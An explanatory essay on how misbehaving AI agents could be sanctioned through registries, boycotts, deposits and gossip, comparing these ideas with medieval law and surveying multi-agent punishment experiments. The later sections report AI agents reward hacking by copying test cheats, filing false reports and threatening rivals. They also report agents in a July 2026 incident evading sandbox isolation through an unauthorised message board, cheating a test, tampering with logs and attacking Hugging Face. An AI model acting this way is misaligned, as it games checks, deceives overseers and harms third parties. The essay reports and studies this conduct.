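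The ban on helping resembles the Icelandic ban on sheltering an outlaw, and it addresses the same weakness, since a boycott fails if enough people keep trading with the target. Open seizure is riskier. In Iceland a court divided the outlaw's property and paid his creditors before the prosecutor took a share. If anyone could seize an AI agent's money, the fastest software would probably get it, and the victim might get nothing.

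### One breach from complaint to refusal

No single proposal covers every step of a dispute, but the proposals can be combined. Suppose a bakery's AI agent orders strong white flour "or equivalent" from a mill's AI agent. The bakery's software checks that the mill's agent is registered, then pays $600 in advance. The mill's agent sends a weaker flour, which saves the mill $200, and the bread does not rise.

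The baker complains and submits the contract and the delivery record. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) would send such disputes to decentralised panels, partly inspired by the online arbitration service Kleros. The panel must decide whether weak flour is "equivalent" to strong flour. It might rule that it is not and order a refund, but have no power to take the money.

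If the mill's owner pays, the matter ends. If she refuses, the registrar suspends her AI agent's registration. Other bakeries' AI agents check the register before ordering and refuse to buy from her agent. The company that supplies the underlying AI model can cut off the agent's access, and a payment firm can freeze the account. The baker can also ask a court to make the registry reveal the owner's name, and then sue her.

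Up to the registrar's decision, this is close to the 1990 model, in which a merchant with an unpaid judgment lost his future trade. Chaffer and colleagues also want rulings to follow an AI agent from one platform to another. That would fix a weakness in the 1990 model, where news of an unpaid judgment might not reach the next market.

However, the punishment is much less decentralised than it looks. If thousands of programs automatically refuse to trade when the registrar changes one entry, individual traders decide very little. The registrar would have far more power than the Icelandic law-speaker, more like the officials who kept banned merchants out of the Champagne fairs. A corrupt registrar could threaten honest owners with suspension and demand bribes, as the judge could in the 1990 paper.

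### Copies and new names

A medieval trader could lie about his name, but it was harder to change his face or his relatives. The owner of an AI agent, however, could copy the agent and register the copy under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens as a new business.

One proposal is to record each AI agent's lineage, so that trading partners can see when a new agent comes from a suspended one. The registrar could put the new agent on probation or refuse to register it. Chaffer and colleagues add that identifiers should be non-transferable, so that an offender cannot buy a clean one. According to Hadfield and colleagues, a register would have to track agents as they are copied, split or merged, and work for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as 20 years.

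Lineage records help only if someone reports the lineage. The mill's owner could use a freely available model, have a cousin register it, and say nothing about the old AI agent. Trading partners could protect themselves by distrusting every AI agent without a long record, but this would also shut out honest newcomers.

It is also unclear how many copies should share the punishment. Suppose the mill runs 100 identical AI agents and one of them sends bad flour. If only that one is suspended, the other 99 may do the same thing. Suspending all 100 punishes 99 that have done nothing wrong, though this makes more sense for identical software than for a man's cousins. Leibo and colleagues also describe a system in which an offender's supervisors, partners and later copies all face consequences. Like the medieval practice of holding a whole town liable for a merchant's debt, this would give the group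 a reason to watch its members.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies and other companies' programs end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the programs no longer exist, and it is hard even to say how many AI agents took part.

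One proposed solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. Every action on the company's behalf would need a digital certificate, and the company would bear any penalties, whichever copies of an AI agent it used. A new copy would have no money of its own unless the company gave it some. This avoids deciding which copies count as the same AI agent, but a legal system would have to create such companies and recognise their certificates.

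Permanent records also have drawbacks. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should put an AI agent on a blacklist forever. They cite research suggesting that long records can lead customers to concentrate on a few established traders, and that erasing some records may help. They also warn that AI agents might erase or falsify their own records. They cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which such tampering always destroys cooperation among long-lived players, but not always among those with medium-length lives.

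### Nothing to seize

A judgment against an AI agent is worth little if the agent has no property. Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. An AI agent's owner could similarly have to put up a deposit or buy insurance before the agent could trade.

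Suppose the mill has deposited $1,000. Sending weak flour saves it $200 but costs it the $600 refund, so the mill loses money by cheating once if the baker is sure to complain and win. An honest mill loses only the interest it could have earned on the deposit elsewhere, which is $50 a year at 5 percent.

But software can make many deals at once. If the mill's AI agent sends weak flour to 50 bakeries before the first ruling, the mill saves $10,000 and risks only the $1,000 deposit. The deposit has to rise with the value of unfinished deals, or the registry has to limit how many deals an agent can have open. A cap on the owner's liability also means that some victims are not fully compensated. If one bad delivery causes $5,000 of damage, the baker can recover at most $1,000 from the fund.

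### No interest in future trade

All the historical mechanisms that punished wrongdoers with lost trade worked only if the wrongdoers cared about the future. An AI agent that exists to complete one purchase has no later trade to lose. Kolt (2026) argues more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents, because people cannot interpret the agents' decisions and the agents act at great speed and scale. Hadfield and Koh add that even developers cannot be sure what goals an AI agent is pursuing.

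Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, whatever its goal. A fine that takes those resources away can therefore deter it even if it has no respect for the law. They also expect A-corps that choose bad managers to lose money and fail, leaving better-run ones in the market.

This is a reasonable answer for AI agents that run for years and have money to protect. It works less well for short-lived ones, and a company's failure comes too late to help anyone it has already harmed. In those cases the threat has to deter the owner, who usually cares about future trade. If the bakeries refuse to deal with any AI agent the mill's owner registers, the owner loses their trade whether or not a particular copy acts to preserve itself.

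### Owners within reach of the courts

The strongest objection to the analogy is that AI agents usually act for people or companies that ordinary courts can reach. Medieval Icelanders had no police to enforce their rights, whereas someone wronged through an AI agent can usually sue the person or company it acts for, in a country where officials enforce court judgments. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that existing commercial checks seem robust. If an AI agent tries to spend more than its user's credit limit, for example, the payment fails. The paper accepts that there are gaps. A restaurant that deals with an AI agent with no financial guarantor might be able to seek compensation only from the agent's developer, if it can find out who that is.

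Making owners liable for everything their AI agents do would close much of this gap. Hadfield and Koh doubt that existing law would go that far, because it rarely holds people responsible for actions they could not foresee or control. Someone who tells an AI agent to "go make $1 million" may have little idea what it will do. Leibo and colleagues add that an owner may be dead or hidden behind anonymous companies. In those cases, they propose treating the AI agent itself as the defendant, as maritime law lets a court arrest and sell a ship when it cannot reach the owner.

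Arbel and colleagues make a different argument for punishing AI agents directly, by comparing them to employees. If a Wal-Mart employee kills someone, Wal-Mart may be partly to blame, but nobody thinks the law should punish only the company. The employee is often the one person who could have prevented the killing. The comparison works only if penalties change what an AI agent does, which is less certain than it is for an employee.

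Getting owners to register also conflicts with keeping them careful. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes rewarding registration with limited liability, which courts could set aside in some cases. This could lead owners to register more AI agents, but an owner who can lose only a fixed amount has less reason to supervise them. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that people could use legal personhood for AI agents to shift liability away from themselves. They point out that existing law on property, companies and negligence can deal with many harms without granting agents personhood.

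### People who never chose to deal

Arbel and colleagues agree that traders would often demand proof of registration voluntarily, but they give several reasons why this will not be enough. The most important is that AI agents can harm bystanders. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated car, or a neighbour whose roof a drone damages, never made a deal with the AI agent and so had no chance to refuse one.

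Other people could still refuse to deal with the car's operator after the accident. The fear of this third-party punishment might make the operator more careful, but even a successful boycott would not pay the injured pedestrian's hospital bill. Passengers who have had safe journeys also have little reason to give up a cheap ride for the pedestrian's sake. He is like the peasant in Hadfield and Weingast's model, whom the institution could ignore because the boycott did not need his help.

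In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Refusing to trade with the agents would not have protected Hugging Face. Ordinary law was more useful, because investigators eventually traced the attack to OpenAI, which can be taken to court. Hadfield and colleagues worry that future attacks could be harder to trace.

Refusal also fails when a trading partner does not want to know who it is dealing with. A seller of illegal goods may prefer an anonymous customer, and an honest shop may skip the identity check because it costs money and might drive customers away. Some AI agents may present false credentials. An agent that banks refuse to serve might turn to cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI agents not to use cryptocurrency without human approval, but this would not stop someone from training or modifying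 a model to use it anyway.

Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should require AI agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check their registration. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused, and anyone using false credentials could face criminal penalties. A narrower version would cover only areas such as finance, health care and driving. These proposals give the state a larger role than Hadfield and colleagues think is needed to start. Both could be right, since businesses might set up a register voluntarily but still need a law to make careless traders use it.

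### What existed by late 2026

Some of the technical parts were available. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists protocols that connect AI agents to outside resources (MCP), let them make payments (x402), and record their identity and past behaviour (ERC-8004). But recording bad behaviour does not make anyone refuse to trade with the agent responsible. In August 2026 Hadfield and colleagues wrote that the infrastructure to identify, track and control AI agents was still missing.

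Most government schemes were only proposals:

| Place | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Senator Mark Warner had proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents |
| Delaware | A proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" |
| Argentina | A bill before Congress for companies that people own and AI agents operate |
| Estonia | A draft plan for a code linking an AI agent to a person |

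CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports the Warner proposal, and Hadfield and colleagues describe the proposals in Delaware and Argentina. Estonia had narrowed its plan to one AI agent per person, with none for companies at first. Experts still warned that the plan could create security risks and miss its goals, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The US government had no common way for its agencies to identify AI agents, the official Doug Cossa said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

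The European Union had gone further by passing a law that requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes this as a first step. The requirement covers only a narrow class of systems, and The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that internet standards groups were still discussing how to identify AI agents at a meeting in San Francisco. According to Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, some AI agents signed their internet traffic, but others worked through a customer's own browser and could look exactly like the customer. A shop cannot refuse to deal with an unregistered AI agent if it mistakes the agent for a person. Loosemore therefore advises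 businesses to limit the actions themselves, with spending caps, requests for confirmation and a way to undo mistakes.

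## Whether AI agents enforce rules on one another: experiments

Hadfield and Weingast's theory predicts that once a public institution has classified an act as a wrong, people the act did not harm will punish it even at a loss to themselves. An experimenter could test this by letting AI agents give up some of their own resources to punish others, then comparing groups that hear public rulings with groups that don't. The experiments published by late 2026 don't seem to make this comparison. Many test only whether AI agents obey a rule, and most of the experiments that allow punishment give the agents no ruling to act on.

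In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield and co-authors ask AI agents to help punish wrongdoing. They count mockery, criticism and exclusion from the group as punishment, as well as fines.

### Programs that learned from rewards

The earliest experiments used simple simulated players. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) studied groups with "silly" rules, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Watching others enforce these rules helped members judge whether the group would also punish serious wrongs. Groups with silly rules coped better when members began to doubt that it would.

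Köster and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats actions that earn it rewards. Their simulated foragers had to learn to avoid a berry that poisoned them only after a delay. They learned this better when eating the berry was taboo and other foragers punished those who ate it. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved results further because it gave the foragers more practice at punishing.

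*Altared Environments*, an undated draft paper, made the rule visible. Sixteen learning agents could plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries ripened fastest when most were the same colour, but planting earned nothing, so each agent had a reason to leave it to others. Eight agents preferred red berries and eight preferred green. An agent could "zap" another, and both lost 10 points. If the target was not marked as having planted red, the environment gave the zapper 20 points, for a net gain of 10.

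One group could visit an altar, in the middle of the map, that displayed a red berry. A second group had the same rule and rewards but no altar, so its rule was hidden. A third group had no rule, and its members could zap without penalty. The third group never settled on a colour. In each of the other two, more than 95 percent of the berries ended up the same colour, but the group with the altar earned more from its berries throughout training. The altar group's correct zaps also became more frequent, while the group with the hidden rule largely stopped zapping.

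Both groups received the same rewards, so the difference probably came from the altar. The result is fairly direct evidence that a public classification helps independent agents punish the same acts. Each correct zap earned 10 points, so the experiment does not show that agents would punish at a loss, as Hadfield and Weingast's buyers do.

### Finding out which rule applies

*Normative Modules* (2024) tested public classifications on language-model agents. One or more institutions announced which harvesting behaviour they approved of. In one experiment, the other agents ignored the only institution and criticised anyone who followed it. In another, they all followed the same institution and criticised anyone who didn't. An agent with an extra component for learning such norms generally adhered more closely than a standard agent to the institution that the others respected.

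This experiment measured obedience. The researchers fixed in advance what the other agents would punish, so it could not show whether a ruling would have persuaded those agents to punish someone. *NormGym* (2026) also tests obedience. It places a newcomer in a community with a hidden rule, which the newcomer must work out by watching whom the others punish. A boycott needs this skill because traders have to know whose rulings the others follow, but a trader can know that and still keep buying from a cheat.

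In *SCARCE* (2026), AI agents working together on software sometimes set their own rules for later rounds.

### Paying to punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) charged AI agents tokens for punishing one another. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Each agent also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. A token spent on a reward gave another agent one token, and a token spent on punishment took three away.

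Suppose all seven agents join the group that allows punishment. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15.4, because contributing them would have returned only 4.6. If the other six each spend one token on punishing it, it loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. If only five do, it loses 15 and still comes out slightly ahead. So unless someone spends more than one token, the punishment works only if all six take part, as with Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers.

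The AI agents rewarded one another more often than they punished. In the human experiment on which the game was based, people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while none of the nine models gave more than 0.88. Llama-3.3-70B almost always chose the group that allowed punishment and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people's 18.3, but it gave only about one punishment for every 17 rewards. One reason may be that a reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens.

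Models built for step-by-step reasoning cooperated less. For example, o1-mini chose the group with punishments only 28 percent of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens on average. These models are now old, and the researchers could afford only one run each for two of them.

Later work also found that punishment does not affect AI agents as it affects people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but lowered AI agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) could make the same comparison for nine models, and punishment lowered contributions in four of them. The agents punished one another, but those punished did not respond by contributing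 more.

In Piedrahita's game, nobody announced how much an agent ought to contribute, so an agent that lost tokens may not have known what it had done wrong. A public ruling might make that clear, but these experiments did not include one.

Games with a common fund do not test punishment by outsiders, because everyone in the group loses when someone withholds money. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) tested it by making GPT-4o an observer who could pay to punish someone else's selfishness. Every agent punished when none had an assigned personality. The rate varied among agents with personalities and fell by 16 percent when the decision was private, which the paper attributes to concern for reputation. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models watched one player divide 30 points with another, and the models then decided whether to spend up to 9 points to punish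 an unfair split. The paper concluded that the models gave emotion priority over cost.

Language models can therefore punish unfairness toward others, at least when they are explicitly given the choice and the unfairness is obvious. Their 100 percent punishment rate makes it doubtful that they weigh the cost of punishing as a business would.

An owner could also tell an AI agent to punish. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents instructed to punish cheats, or to punish those who failed to punish cheats, did so reliably. But when the model had to choose the size of the penalties, cheats took over the population by the second iteration. An owner who gives such instructions also still has to decide whether a boycott is worth the lost trade.

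### Gossip and refusing to help

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues, including Hadfield (2026), studied gossip as a way to punish that uses fewer of the punisher's resources. In each round, one AI agent could give up some of its own resources to help another. No pair met twice, so the recipient could never return the favour. In the version with gossip, the recipient posted a public message about what had happened, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

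If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, an agent who helps gives up 1 now to protect help worth 5 in the next round. When others refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation, helping is worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least 0.2. In general, δ must be at least the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. The game also has to continue indefinitely, because in a known last round nobody has a reputation left to protect.

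The researchers ran each of eight models five times with gossip and five times without:

| Model | Share of rounds with help, no gossip | Share with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
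| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly did not help, even when gossip was possible. This suggests that they were responding to future rewards, and it qualifies Piedrahita's finding that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In Piedrahita's game, the experimenters shuffled the agents' names every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

The AI agents also punished on behalf of others. When the researchers added an agent that never helped anyone, the rest helped it less and less as the reports accumulated. But refusing to help saves the refuser money, so it is more like a merchant's refusal to deal with a debtor in the 1990 law merchant model than a boycott in which buyers give up profitable trade.

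Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told that 1 was good and 0 was bad, and even then several models did worse than with full messages. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's argument, since a public record is of little use if readers don't agree on what it means. But no institution gave rulings in this experiment, so each witness judged for itself, and some lied. When two agents colluded to praise each other and slander the rest, most models still did better than the liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

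Some evidence of similar criticism comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with potentially risky instructions were more likely to draw objections from other agents. *MoltNet* (2026) examined how communities reacted to a flood of posts from a token-trading scheme. At least one complaint appeared in 21 of the 30 flooded communities that discussed the scheme, and in 30 of the 60 that discussed it but had not been flooded. The complaints in the second group look like criticism by outsiders. However, a single complaint was enough for a community to count, and complaining takes an AI agent almost no effort.

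### False reports

AI agents can also only report wrongdoing and leave the punishment to a platform, as Athenian volunteers reported offenders to officials. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated this in an advertising market, a market for chatbots and a shared fishery. All agents knew the rules, which included a ban on deceptive advertising. Half the agents were "bad", either because they ran on a model trained on bad medical advice or insecure code, or because they were instructed to win at all costs. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on good advice and secure code.

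At first, the platform removed any agent that another had reported. In the two markets, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to do this, and the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, where a rival's overfishing reduced everyone's future catch, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, apparently because telling the truth served their interests.

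Having a small language model check each report improved results in all 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. Removing agents that filed false reports sometimes worked even better, but it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. The most reliable method gave each reporter a score of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + kF),

where v is its number of confirmed reports and k sets how harshly the platform treats false ones. F is 1 after one false report, 3 after two and 6 after three. With k = 3, a new agent starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.33 after one false report and 0.17 after two. The platform checks an accused agent only when its accusers' scores add up to at least 0.67, so after one false report, an agent's next accusation no longer triggers a check by itself. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

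The design reduces the kind of abuse Athenians complained about in malicious prosecutors. But the platform did all the punishing, and reporting was free. The rules were also public in every version, so the experiment could not measure the effect of publishing them.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

A public verdict can also spread wrongdoing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to write programs, but one test for each program was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

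Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The odds that an agent would copy a cheat were 22 times higher when the cheat was publicly labelled as accepted than when it was labelled as rejected, its acceptance was reversed, or it had no label. But many agents still cheated after a verdict against the cheat. In one experiment, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent when the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat's author had been penalised. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

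One explanation is that rejected cheats stayed in the record, where agents could still see how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing them would stop the cheats from spreading.

These results mainly concern obedience, but some of the experiments included warnings from honest agents. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Three rounds after the first cheating appeared, 30 percent of agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent if they posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well when the official record had accepted the cheat. In smaller teams, 82 percent of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

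Because the experimenters arranged the warnings, the results show that criticism can reduce cheating, but not that AI agents will criticize cheating unprompted. Vaid cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which some agents did report a cheat to the group but had no way to stop it.

Most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model behaves better may depend on the task.

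In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents coordinated on forbidden conduct outside a designed study of cooperation. OpenAI had placed about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the same name that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

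At least one agent refused to take part. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes the agent's reasoning that another agent had probably uploaded malicious data. By refusing, the agent obeyed a rule, but its refusal alone would not have stopped the others.

The message board let the agents learn what others were doing, which a boycott also requires, but they used it to cheat together. Unlike traders deciding whether to punish a cheat, they faced the same test and could benefit from one another's methods. The incident shows that separating AI agents is not enough to keep them independent.

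### What fixed payoffs leave out

In a game with fixed payoffs, the experimenter sets the value of each act beforehand. An agent that keeps all its tokens has plainly contributed nothing, so a court would have little to decide. Hadfield and Weingast expect public rulings to matter most in disputes like whether weak flour is "equivalent" to strong flour, which the players never have to settle.

The rules of a game also limit how a wrongdoer can respond. Agents in Piedrahita's experiment could not send messages, so they could not threaten a punisher. Ye and Steinhardt allowed private messages, and a few bad agents used them to threaten competitors or recruit others to file reports. OpenAI's agents used a channel that was not supposed to exist.

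Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that a real society of AI agents would need shared rules, autonomy, members with their own objectives, and a large population that keeps interacting. They find that existing systems have only some of these. When every player runs on the same model, for example, the players may coordinate easily just because they reason alike, while AI agents working for rival companies might not.

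Tokens in a simulation also have no value outside it. A shop that boycotts a supplier loses real money, and its owner can change the AI agent's instructions after a bad month. The agents may recognise a famous game from their training text and repeat what economists have written about it. In Piedrahita's experiment, agents whose cooperation declined were 32 percentage points more likely than cooperative ones to justify their choices with standard game theory. An experiment using an unfamiliar commercial dispute would better show how agents would treat a dishonest supplier.
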